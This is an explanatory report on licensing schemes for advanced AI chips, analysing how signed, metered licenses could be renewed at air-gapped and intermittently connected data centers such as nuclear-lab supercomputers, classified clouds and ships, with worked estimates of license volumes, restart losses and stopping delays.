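# Licensing AI chips in air-gapped and disconnected data centers

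## How a chip license works and what changes without a network

Chip licensing is a proposed way of controlling who can use advanced AI hardware. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized processors, such as Nvidia's H100, working together in a data center. Under a licensing scheme, each of these chips would run only while it held a valid license, which is a signed digital message that lets one chip run for a set time or do a set amount of work. When the license ran out, the chip would stop or slow down drastically until somebody loaded the next one. The license authority, which signs the licenses, could be a government regulator, a chipmaker, a treaty organization, or several of these acting together.

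Licensing gives an authority some control over chips it cannot find or physically access, because it can withhold the next license. But some sites are disconnected for legitimate reasons. Certain government, military and research clusters are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet, and other sites have only an intermittent connection. Their chips would still need license renewals, which would have to arrive by some other route.

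As of December 2026, no chipmaker appears to sell an AI chip that works this way. The mechanism is known only from designs on paper and a few related products.

### The license, the meter and the halt

A licensing mechanism has three parts: a license that states how much the chip may do, a meter on the chip that counts what it has done, and a throttling action that slows the chip or cuts it off once the count reaches the allowance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes this division from a January 2024 report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It also warns against confusing the operating license, which the chip reads, with an export license, which is a government permit for a sale or shipment abroad.

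A chip tells a real license from a forged one by checking a public-key signature. The authority that issues licenses keeps a private key secret and uses it to compute a signature over the exact contents of each license. Every chip stores the matching public key, which doesn't need to be secret because it can check signatures but can't feasibly be used to make them. If someone changes even one digit of the license, the check fails. The chip can run this check without contacting anyone, and anyone can deliver the license on any medium, because tampering with the file would only make it invalid.

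Kulp and colleagues list several quantities the meter could count, including elapsed time, energy, bytes moved to memory and multiply-accumulate operations (the basic step of neural-network arithmetic). Modern AI chips already track many of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites RAND's finding that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, traffic between chips and power draw. A designer would still have to add logic to compare those counts with a licensed maximum. Ansari considers this approach the weakest against a hostile owner, because chipmakers built the counters for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them.

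O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip without a valid license could lose all its capabilities, lose only one of them, such as memory transfers, or keep working at a reduced level. If the chip ran at 1 percent of its normal speed, a one-month training run would take more than eight years.

### From two policy reports to a firmware design

RAND's report came out in the same month as *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Both reports responded to US export controls on AI chips. RAND was looking for technical measures that might exempt some chips from those controls. *Secure, Governable Chips* argued that broad controls hurt American firms and are hard to enforce against smugglers, and that a chip which runs only under license would allow narrower controls.

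The CNAS proposal puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module blocks the chip unless its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware) is up to date and, where the rules require one, its operating license is current. The proposal compares this to the product keys that unlock commercial software. It expected a staged rollout, starting with firmware versions on chips exported to places where diversion is likely and adding better physical protection later. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security.

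Neither report gave a detailed design. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives one, intended to be the simplest version that a firmware update could deliver. The design relies on three features that many chips already have.

- Secure boot: the chip starts only if its firmware carries the chipmaker's signature. Without it, an owner could load firmware with the licensing code removed.
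- Rollback protection: a counter that can only go up records the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. Without it, an owner could reinstall genuine firmware from before licensing began.
- Secure non-volatile memory: storage that keeps its contents when the power is off and that an owner cannot easily rewrite. The chip needs it to keep track of which licenses it has used.

A license in this design is a small file that contains an allowance in clock cycles, one chip's identity number (the device ID) and a license number. Petrie chose clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. The example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last 500,000 seconds, or a little under six days, at an assumed two billion cycles a second.

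After secure boot, the chip goes through a loop:

1. At start-up, or when the last allowance has run out, it searches its memory for an unused license. It accepts a license only if the device ID matches its own, the license number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is a sensible figure (not negative, for example) and the signature fits the authority's public key.
2. If it finds no such license, it outputs an error message requesting more and does no computation until a valid one arrives.
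3. If it finds one, it records the license number in secure memory, so that the same license cannot serve twice, and raises its meter by the licensed amount. The chip then works normally.
4. Each clock cycle lowers the meter. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 1.

Small details of this loop matter much more at a site with no network link. Nothing in the license depends on fresh information from the chip, so an authority that knows the device IDs could sign a year's supply in advance for the site to store. This is convenient, but it would also let an owner stockpile licenses in case the authority stops signing. Because a license limits cycles and not calendar time, an unused license for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles stays valid for years. The order of use also matters, because a chip that uses license 7 before license 6 will never accept license 6.

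When a chip loses power, the unused part of its current license is lost, because saving that part would require memory that the chip can rewrite but an attacker cannot. At a connected site, a replacement license might arrive within minutes.

A chip also needs space to record used licenses. Petrie suggests eFuses, tiny links on the chip that can be burned only once, and guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license burns one fuse, a chip running continuously for five years would need about 316 licenses of the size in the example, but only 61 if each covered 30 days. Larger licenses save fuses, but the authority then has to wait longer for a chip to stop. For chips with no secure memory, Petrie offers a different method, in which the chip sends a request containing random data and the authority signs a reply to that particular request.

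The design also requires trust in the chipmaker. The firmware contains the authority's public key, and the chipmaker signs the firmware. The chipmaker, or anyone who stole its signing key, could therefore issue an update with a different public key.

### What exists in late 2026

Petrie thought that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and deploy it within a year. The job looked easier than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some of its graphics cards in 2021, because a license check does not have to tell one kind of work from another. The H100 seemed to have the necessary features, but Petrie inferred this from a passage in Nvidia's product brief and could not tell how much secure memory was free.

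More than two years later, offline licensing still does not exist on current hardware, and nobody can retrofit it to chips that do not already have certain firmware, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Many chips now in use would stay outside any scheme for the rest of their working lives. Ansari places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature of 20 governance mechanisms. Both judgments are more recent than Petrie's optimistic one, but they do not rule out an update for chips that turn out to have the right features.

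The measures that have moved forward in 2026 concern location. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require makers to verify where advanced chips are, to catch smuggling to China. In November it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). In December Nvidia began requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification tool and accept physical checks on site, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). These measures track chips without making their operation depend on a license that somebody has to renew.

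The closest commercial system is Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a licensing system already in use. Intel's customers buy licenses that unlock particular functions of a processor. This is a useful precedent for the license file and the check but a poor one for the rest, because Intel sells extra features to willing buyers, while an AI chip license would have to stop an owner who wants to run the chip without permission.

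### Who would sign, and for what purpose

A licensed chip works as a deadman's switch, a device that stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses this design because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, physically shielded and offline. The design spreads thousands of small checking circuits across each chip, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the logic around them.

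Proposals differ on what the authority would use this power for. Theft is the simplest case, since a stolen chip becomes useless once its allowance runs out. Smuggling is harder because a smuggler can keep applying for licenses in the original buyer's name. Petrie's 2024 paper relies on random inspections to catch this. If inspectors find chips missing, the authority stops signing licenses for those device IDs. The same paper would let regulators delay licenses more broadly if a frontier AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest, proposing licensing as part of a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs, with a national regulator or a treaty body setting the quotas.

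The acceptable delay differs greatly among these purposes. A stolen chip that runs for one more month gives the thief a month of computing, but an emergency halt that takes a month may come too late to be useful. A renewal method that suits export control can therefore be too slow for an emergency halt, so whether licensing works at a disconnected site depends on its purpose.

The question of who should approve licenses is just as open. CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew them. Petrie advises against giving the manufacturer this role, because it might hesitate to refuse a customer for fear of bad publicity, but would let it distribute licenses that a regulator had signed. Petrie also suggests requiring several regulators to sign each license, or some fraction of them such as two thirds, so that one stolen key would not be enough to forge licenses. The choice matters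 especially for a military site, because whoever signs its licenses could also refuse to sign them.

### What "offline" leaves open

The literature calls the mechanism offline licensing. "Offline" means that the chip verifies the signature and counts down the allowance itself, without contacting a server. The term doesn't cover how the next license gets to the chip, which is most of the problem at a disconnected site.

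People were arguing about chip licensing before the think-tank reports appeared. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* (porby, 2023), posted on the forum LessWrong in June, proposed that AI chips should disable themselves unless they received a periodic "green light" from a regulator. The regulator would withhold the signal if an owner could not document where the hardware had come from or turned auditors away. Porby did not expect the scheme to stop an extremely capable adversary, and thought it would be most useful in countries where large companies mostly obey the law.

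One commenter under *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* objected that a chip that has to "dial home" would disable any large system that must stay air-gapped, for instance because it handles classified data, sensitive personal records or trade secrets. The commenter added that whoever controlled the chips' permission to run would hold a kill switch over any critical infrastructure that used them. The commenter thought both effects would badly damage national security, and recalled the Clipper chip, a failed American attempt to regulate encryption through hardware.

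A reply defending the proposal said the system needs no outside connection, only a small cryptographic token that people can carry into an air-gapped site reasonably securely. It added that regulators could write separate rules for places where even that is impossible. Another commenter wrote, "There is no problem with air gap," and described a license file containing a hardware ID and a duration. The authority would sign the file, and a license server inside the closed network would verify it.

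The replies are right that a public-key signature can be checked without a network, but the proposed server adds less than it seems to. If it holds only the public key, it can verify and hand out licenses, but those must still be signed elsewhere and brought in. If it holds a private key, it can sign new licenses itself, which puts the power to renew in the owner's building. Delivering the license as a file also doesn't answer the worry about a kill switch, because the mechanism is meant to let someone stop the chips by withholding a license, however it is delivered. The defender's answer to that objection was political: American regulators would control the signal for American owners, and other countries could set up their own agencies.

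Later papers add little to the short answer. Al Ramiah and colleagues state that licensing "can function even in air-gapped environments" and that licenses could be delivered on physical media. Petrie's 2024 paper covers one half of the exchange, in which the owner of air-gapped chips collects their device IDs and sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary. The 2025 design lists satellite links and the physical transport of storage devices as emergency fallbacks, and briefly notes that the data each chip must send out could worry the operators of air-gapped sites. O'Gara and colleagues list air-gapping as an open research question for location checks but not for licensing.

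The claim may still be right, but nobody has worked it through. A disk can carry a license, but someone needs permission to bring it into a classified building, and perhaps to take another one out. Each chip needs a license, with extras for restarts and failures. Chips that hold enough allowance to last until the next delivery will keep running until that allowance is used up, even if the authority decides to stop them sooner.

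### An example site

These quantities are easier to compare using a hypothetical site with 10,000 AI chips, no outside link and a courier who visits every 30 days. The size is reasonable because Petrie's 2025 paper aims to prevent unauthorized use on the scale of 10,000 chips or more.

At two billion cycles a second, the example license in the 2024 design lasts about 5.8 days. A chip running without a break for 30 days uses about 5.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, so it needs six licenses, which together last just under 35 days. For 10,000 chips, the courier must bring 60,000 licenses. In one power cut, a chip can lose most of the license it is using, up to 5.8 days of work, which could leave it idle for about the last day before the courier returns.

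The authority could instead sign one 30-day license per chip, which would reduce the number of files to 10,000. But a power cut on the second day would then erase nearly the whole month's allowance, and all 10,000 chips would sit idle for four weeks unless the site had spare licenses.

The stopping delay is the time between the authority's decision to stop renewing licenses and the chips halting. If the authority decided one day after the courier's visit, chips with a single 30-day license would run for another 29 days, and chips with six smaller licenses for nearly 34. Chips at a connected site on daily licenses would stop within a day.

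## Which data centers are disconnected, and how strictly

The example site is a single building that only a courier can reach. Real disconnected sites vary in what may cross their boundary, which determines how their chips could renew a license. A site that lets files in but nothing out can receive licenses, but its chips can't send requests or attestations (signed reports about themselves) to the authority. A ship may be allowed to send and receive all of these, but can do so only when its satellite link works.

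Air-gapped sites also differ in how isolated they are. Some are single rooms with no outside connection. Others belong to a closed network that connects approved buildings and users to each other but not to the internet. Licenses delivered to one entry point on a closed network could serve many sites, while a single room needs its own delivery.

Operators publish few of their access rules, so much of this comparison is inference from known cases and ordinary practice.

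| Type of site | Data going in | Data coming out | Who can reach the chips | How often people and equipment enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified cloud | Yes, after security checks | To the same closed network; elsewhere only after review | The provider's cleared staff | Routinely, for maintenance and expansion |
| Classified supercomputer | Yes, after security checks | To the same closed network; elsewhere only after review | Laboratory staff and cleared vendor engineers | Routinely for repairs; a new machine every few years |
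| Ship, forward base or remote station | Yes, when the link works | Yes, unless transmitting would reveal a position | Crew or station staff | At port calls and supply runs, sometimes months apart |
| Private or foreign-government cluster | The owner decides | The owner decides, often strictly | The owner's staff and contractors | Probably often, but owners publish little |
| Frontier AI cluster isolated to protect its models (proposed) | Yes | Little, perhaps through a narrow link | Vetted staff, and inspectors in some proposals | Often, because large clusters need constant repair |

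### Sites that share a closed network

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, runs OpenAI's o3 model on a supercomputer called Venado. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026) reports that the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. But scientists use the model from their desktop computers, including some at Sandia in Albuquerque and at Lawrence Livermore in California, more than a thousand kilometers away. Venado is air-gapped in that it cannot renew a license over the internet, but data moves between it and other sites every day.

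The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency responsible for all three laboratories, is extending this kind of connection. In June 2026 it announced a classified cloud with Amazon Web Services. According to NNSA (2026), the cloud will connect the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites and support its AI work. It is the first cloud with agency-wide authorization to process Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons information.

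None of these networks is known to carry chip licenses, but a license is an ordinary file and could travel the same way. If ten sites the size of the example site shared a closed network, one courier could bring all 100,000 monthly licenses to a single entry point. But a closed network usually handles one level of classification. A license that enters a Secret network would not automatically reach a Top Secret one, so the authority would need a separate entry point for each level.

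A network outage can affect every site that relies on the network. On November 17, 2026, *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported an outage on NSA Net, a classified network of the US National Security Agency. There were no immediate signs of a cyberattack, and the cause may have been a series of software upgrades. If chips at several sites received daily licenses through such a network, an outage of more than a day would stop all of them at once. A reserve of licenses at each site would prevent this, but the chips would then take longer to stop if licenses were deliberately withheld.

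### Classified supercomputers

The best-documented air-gapped machines belong to the American nuclear laboratories. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, cost $600 million and handles classified work on the US nuclear stockpile, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). The online technical reference *El Capitan* lists 44,544 AMD MI300A chips and a peak power of 34.8 megawatts. It is more than four times the size of the example site. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). With the license size and clock speed in Petrie's example, El Capitan would need about 267,000 licenses every 30 days and Venado about 15,000.

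Both machines started outside classified networks and moved onto them later. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that El Capitan's compute hardware arrived in the spring of 2024 and that staff of its builder, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), installed it through May. Administrators gained access in June, and the first users then worked on an unclassified network. The machine moved to the classified environment in March 2025. Venado made a similar move in 2025, a year after it was built.

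A license authority could use those months to record every chip's identity number, check the firmware and load the first licenses over an ordinary connection, before the machine was disconnected. Future machines may not have such a period. Los Alamos National Laboratory plans to run its next weapons supercomputer, Mission, exclusively in the classified space from 2027, so the authority might have to register the chips at the factory or during installation.

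People and equipment keep entering after a machine has moved behind the boundary. LeGendre and Bertsch describe how El Capitan's management software detects faulty hardware and takes it out of service. Somebody then has to repair or replace it. Whole machines also turn over quickly. Vox reports that a supercomputer at Los Alamos once lasted five or six years on average and now lasts three to five. The first part of Mission, called Starlight, is due in late 2026, with full deployment of Mission and its sister machine Vision in 2027 and 2028, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). Starlight has two racks of 72 Nvidia Rubin chips each, or 144 in all.

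Los Alamos has already let people carry in files much larger than a license. In May 2025, OpenAI staff arrived under armed escort with locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, the numbers that make up the trained model. The weights were for Venado, a machine with no internet connection. According to Vox, Venado moved to its secure network only in August, so the delivery doesn't show how easily a file can enter a classified network every month.

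One building can also contain machines that are isolated to very different degrees. Tuolumne, a smaller machine similar in design to El Capitan, does unclassified work in the same data center. Its chips could in principle renew their licenses over a network, while El Capitan's renewals would have to come by courier. A licensing scheme would therefore have to set rules for each machine and include checks for chips moved between machines.

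### Classified clouds

A cloud provider can run an air-gapped data center for many government customers. Amazon opened its first Top Secret region, a group of data centers that customers use remotely, in 2014, and describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. It opened a Secret region in 2017 and had added a second region at each level by 2025. Customers connect to these regions from their own offices over closed networks.

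Customers can reach some government clouds over the internet, including Amazon's GovCloud regions. According to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*, these regions handle sensitive but unclassified work. They are physically and logically separate from Amazon's commercial cloud, but because they are connected to the internet, their chips could probably renew licenses much as commercial chips would.

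Two developments in 2026 are bringing more companies into classified computing. In June AWS launched a Secret cloud for private industry's classified workloads (Konkel 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). In July CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to leading laboratories, announced that it would partner with the defense contractor Leidos to run its platform in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the sealed rooms where US agencies store and analyze classified intelligence. Constantin (2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*) reports that Leidos will handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations, and describes clearance as a tighter constraint than chip supply.

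A license authority's couriers and inspectors would also need clearance to enter, or would have to hand their files to someone who had it. In a cloud, that person might work for the provider, in which case the provider would be installing the licenses meant to control it. A national laboratory that runs its own machines would be in the same position.

### Ships, forward bases and remote stations

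A ship, a forward military base or a polar research station may have no rule against sending data out, but its link can be slow, expensive or unavailable for weeks. Federal computing strategy has for years assumed reliable connections and centralized computing, according to Jim Nottingham's FedScoop commentary *What outer space teaches federal agencies about secure AI infrastructure* (2026), but that assumption fails at such sites.

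Some of these sites can receive data more easily than they can send it. A warship hiding its position may stop transmitting but still receive broadcasts. It could receive a license that the authority had signed in advance, but not request a new one. Visits are also irregular. A ship takes on people and parts in port, and a polar station may have no visitors all winter, so a fixed 30-day courier schedule would suit neither.

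There is very little public evidence on how many AI chips are in such places. Government Executive's *Modular, mobile data centers bring powerful AI capabilities to the mission’s edge* (2026), which is sponsored content for mobile AI data centers, shows that vendors expect to find buyers, but not how many units are in the field. Power and cooling are scarce at mobile sites, so most are probably far smaller than the example site.

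A small site could still matter if it joined others. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that distributed training could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers. A ship with a poor link would be poorly suited to such a run, and an isolated room could not take part at all. Several air-gapped sites on one fast closed network could take part, and nobody monitoring the internet would see their traffic.

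### Private and foreign-government clusters

Companies may isolate a cluster to protect trade secrets, medical records or an AI model. The owner usually sets the boundary and can change it, for example by allowing one small outgoing message a day. A contractor with classified data can't make that choice, because the government sets the rules.

If an American regulator or chipmaker signed the licenses, foreign governments might also suspect that its courier, storage device or license server could give American intelligence access. A foreign ministry might accept a license file that it could inspect and copy onto its own media, but refuse a sealed machine. Neither companies nor governments appear to have published a reliable count of the AI chips in disconnected clusters, so even their rough scale is uncertain.

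### How much AI compute is disconnected

Nobody appears to have published how much of the world's AI compute is in air-gapped sites, as a share of the total. The nuclear laboratories disclose the size of individual machines, but intelligence agencies generally don't. Adding up the known cases would therefore give only a minimum.

In the largest announced government build-out, Amazon plans to invest up to $50 billion and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, with construction starting in 2026. That is about 37 times El Capitan's peak power. Amazon doesn't break the capacity down among its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, so the air-gapped share is unknown. If only a tenth went to air-gapped regions, they would gain about 130 megawatts, almost four times El Capitan's peak power. If most of it did, air-gapped government sites would rank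 among the larger concentrations of AI chips anywhere.

The total is a plan, not a count of working machines, but it is large enough that we can't safely assume air-gapped sites will remain rare.

### Why frontier AI clusters may join them

The clusters that train the most capable models are the most important ones for a licensing scheme to cover, but they may become harder to reach as operators protect model weights from theft. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of the whole training run without paying for it. The highest level of RAND's security scale for model weights, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, calls for strong isolation of the systems that hold them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* also argues for fortress-like data centers modeled on SCIFs. It notes that anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy the weights, even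 though they can take up terabytes.

How many clusters end up isolated will depend partly on who enforces security. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare mandatory government standards with a scheme for federal suppliers, an industry certificate and voluntary cooperation. They expect mandatory standards to protect best against theft by states and to cover every developer of high-risk models, but at the highest cost to industry. These standards would include audits and in-person inspections, so outsiders would already be entering the buildings. The voluntary options would leave more of the decision about isolation to each company.

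A data center isolated to protect model weights can be less strictly isolated than one that protects classified information. Scher and Thiergart suggest severely limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside, which can carry the text of a model's answers but not the data exchanged in distributed training. They also propose keeping weights inside a data center with strong security and monitoring it closely.

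A narrow link of this kind would allow licensing. At an assumed 1,000 bytes per chip, monthly requests from the whole example site would total 10 megabytes. At that rate, a thief would need more than 8,000 years to smuggle out one terabyte of weights. A size limit is not enough for a classified site, because even a single sentence can be secret, so reviewers have to check each message's contents as well as its length. A description of a new training method would also fit easily into 10 megabytes, so a developer that wanted to protect its methods as well as its weights might refuse even the narrow link.

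## What a chip and the license authority must send each other

A courier can bring licenses into the example site every 30 days, but the site's owner may not want anything carried out. One-way renewal can work under that restriction because the authority can sign new licenses for the chips without receiving anything from them. In two-way renewal, the authority must sign each license in response to a new message from a chip, so that message has to leave the site before a usable license can come in.

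### Numbered licenses

Petrie's 2024 firmware design allows one-way renewal. Once the owner has sent the authority a list of the chips' device IDs, the authority can sign numbered licenses without receiving anything more from the site. If each license is 200 bytes, one 30-day license for each of the 10,000 chips would total 2 megabytes.

The list of IDs has to stay current. When a technician replaces a broken chip, the new one has a different ID, and the authority can't license it until the owner reports the change. Owners could avoid this delay by registering spare chips in advance.

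Stockpiling licenses gives the authority a stronger reason to want data from the site. Petrie suggests that regulators could discourage it by demanding attestations that chips have used their old licenses before issuing more. Those reports would have to leave the site every month, so the design stays one-way only if the authority gives up this check or relies on inspectors to do it.

### Requests that need an answer

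Petrie's fallback for chips without secure memory needs messages in both directions. At each boot, the chip asks the authority to sign a request containing a nonce, a random number used only once. The signed reply lets the chip perform a set number of operations before it has to ask again. An old license won't work because it was signed for an earlier nonce.

Some commercial software already renews its licenses by passing data both ways across an air gap. F5's *Manage licensing in disconnected (air-gapped) environments* describes the procedure for F5 Insight. The isolated system produces a usage report, which someone transfers to an internet-connected machine. That machine submits the report to F5 and receives a license file, which the isolated system then verifies. As with Intel On Demand, this precedent involves a cooperative customer.

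Timing causes more trouble for an AI chip than the transfer does. A nonce held in ordinary memory disappears when the power goes off, so if the chip restarts while its request is on the way to the authority, the returning license will no longer match and the exchange has to begin again.

### Thousands of nonces per chip

Petrie's 2025 embedded off-switch requires more of these exchanges, because each of the chip's thousands of checking circuits, called security blocks, needs its own license. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or routing data left or right. Each also has its own random number generator, allowance and hardwired copy of the authority's public key.

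To renew its license, each block generates a 128-bit nonce. Logic elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces, and the owner passes them to the authority, which signs each one. The chip then returns each signature to the block that generated the nonce. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which falls by one with every operation the block permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

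Repeated nonces are not a realistic worry. If a million chips each had 1,000 blocks, and each block received two licenses a day for five years, the authority would sign about 3.65 trillion licenses. The chance that a new nonce matches any of them is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>. Petrie's figure is ten times higher because of a multiplication error, but the conclusion is the same.

Petrie estimates the outgoing data at roughly 10 kilobytes per chip and gives no total for a whole site. For the example site, with 1,000 blocks per chip and an assumed 64 bytes per signature, one renewal works out as follows:

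- Going out: 10,000 chips × 1,000 blocks = 10 million nonces. At 16 bytes each, they take up 160 megabytes.
- Coming in: 10 million signatures of 64 bytes each, or 640 megabytes.

With 10,000 blocks per chip, the largest number Petrie considers, both figures would be ten times higher, but the files would still fit on an ordinary memory stick. Signing is also manageable, since an authority producing 10,000 signatures a second would finish 10 million in about 17 minutes.

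Checking what leaves a secret site is much harder. The 160 megabytes could hold the plain text of more than a hundred long books, and a security reviewer can't tell whether they contain only nonces, because encrypted text looks like a list of random numbers.

An insider could try to smuggle out stolen text by substituting it for some nonces, but the returned signatures would not fit the blocks, which would eventually halt. A block with a hidden flaw from the factory is more dangerous, because it could use encrypted data as its nonce and still receive a working license. The owner would have to trust the chip's designers and manufacturer, or have experts take sample chips apart.

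The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers sites that need the strongest protection for model weights, includes guidance for operators on preventing attackers from combining small, harmless-looking operations into a channel for stealing data. The guidance is about programs that run on AI chips, but a monthly file of random numbers raises the same problem.

A single nonce shared by all the blocks on a chip would cut the outgoing file to 160 kilobytes. It would also remove much of the design's security, because an attacker who forced the chip's one nonce generator to repeat a number could reuse an old license for the entire chip. If each block had its own generator, the attacker would have to defeat each one separately.

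### What a restart costs

In the 2025 design, a block's allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that restarts with three weeks left loses all of it and needs a complete new exchange.

Suppose the courier to the example site delivers the answers to last month's requests and picks up new requests on the same visit. A chip that restarts halfway between visits waits 15 days for its request to be picked up and another 30 for the answer. The wait ranges from 30 to 60 days, depending on when the chip restarts, and averages 45. By comparison, *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that rebooting a server on the Delta computing cluster can take up to 48 hours.

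Restarts are routine in large clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 chips. It also reports one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips, which is nearly three times the rate per chip, assuming eight chips per server. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips each.

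*SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that the average time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so scaling these rates to the example site is reasonable. The table assumes 1,250 servers with eight chips each, one server restart per failure and an average wait of 45 days for new licenses.

| Source of the failure rate | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Server restarts in 30 days | Chips restarted | Chips idle at any time, in the long run |
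|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 chips | 2.3 | 86 | 690 | 9% |
| Lablup, 504 chips | 4.9 | 184 | 1,470 | 18% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 chips | 6.4 | 240 | 1,920 | 22% |

These rough estimates are probably somewhat high because not every failure restarts a chip. Of the ten failures in Lablup's cluster that produced a driver error code, eight needed a chip reset or a server reboot, and two needed only a software restart. Petrie specifies that a chip's allowance is zero at power-on but does not say whether a reset without a loss of power would also set it to zero. Failures also tend to recur on the same machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the occasions when operators kept a server out of a training job.

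On the other hand, one faulty chip can force the other chips in its server to restart. Delta's operators restart the whole server even when only one chip needs a reset, because the drivers and other software have to reload anyway. The table also leaves out planned reboots between jobs, such as those to install new firmware.

Operators normally cover failures with spare servers. Lablup's cluster had three, about 5 percent of the total, which would not be enough even at the lowest rate in the table. The spares would also have to stay powered on and licensed, because a spare switched on only after a failure would start with no allowance. If the courier returned with the answers one day after each pickup, the average wait would fall to 16 days and the idle share to between 4 and 9 percent, but the courier would have to make two trips a month.

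A power cut across the site would be much worse, because all 10,000 chips would stop for at least 30 days under the single-visit schedule. Any requests already with the authority would be useless.

The 2024 design handles restarts better. With licenses of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, a chip that restarts loses an average of 2.9 days of allowance, then loads its next license from storage. But every boot uses up a license. Restarting a faulty server six times in one afternoon would use up a month's supply of licenses for all eight of its chips.

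### Keeping chips running between visits

The simplest remedy for the 2024 design is to deliver spare licenses. One spare 5.8-day license per chip would cover most single restarts. At the failure rates above, between 700 and 1,900 chips would need their spares each month, but the courier would have to bring 10,000, because each license works on only one chip and nobody can predict which chips will restart.

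Those spares add almost six days to the stopping delay. They would also pile up every month unless the authority knew which ones the chips had used, and it can learn that only from a report or an inspection. If the chips use random nonces, the authority can't issue spare licenses at all, because it can't sign a license for a nonce that doesn't exist yet.

Another remedy is to let the chip keep its balance when the power goes off. But an owner might copy the chip's memory while the balance is large, use up the balance and then restore the copy. O'Gara and colleagues discuss monotonic counters, which can go up but never down and keep their value without power. A chip could use one to record all the work it has ever done and compare that with the total it has ever been licensed to do. Restoring an old balance would then require lowering the counter.

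Updating such a counter for every operation would be too slow and wear out flash memory. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that stores just enough energy to save the latest count when the power fails. They also suggest saving at regular intervals, such as once an hour, or rounding the count up at each boot. Saving hourly and rounding up at boot would limit the loss from a restart to about an hour's allowance, with 43,800 writes to memory over five years. Designers would still have to stop an attacker from corrupting a save by cutting the power at the right moment. A battery inside a protected enclosure could also preserve the count through an outage.

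This solution suits a chip with one central meter, but in the 2025 design every security block would need its own protected memory. Petrie expects a block to need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ansari thinks that number is already tight with defenses against voltage glitches and attacks that read secrets from power use.

A signing machine inside the site could also answer new nonces within seconds of a restart, but the authority would then have to trust a machine in the owner's building.

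### Making the nonces predictable

Petrie's 2025 paper proposes a variant that would make renewal one-way again. Some blocks would use a counter, because it is hard to verify that a random number generator is trustworthy. The nonce would be the block's permanent ID followed by the number of licenses it has used. To increase the count after each license, the block would burn one antifuse, a single-use element much like an eFuse. About 2,000 antifuses would last for five years of daily licenses.

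Anyone who knows a block's ID and current count can work out all its future nonces. An authority that recorded the 10 million block IDs before the example site was disconnected could therefore sign next month's licenses, or next year's, without receiving anything from the site. Petrie presents the counter as protection against bad random numbers and doesn't discuss this use. After a restart, the allowance still falls to zero, but the site can load the next set of licenses from its own storage.

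The incoming files would be larger than under the 2024 design. One license for every block would still take 640 megabytes, and a 30-day supply of daily licenses would take 19.2 gigabytes. The licenses would also have to be loaded in order, because a block at count 7 can't use the license for count 8. The 2024 design allows a chip to skip a number.

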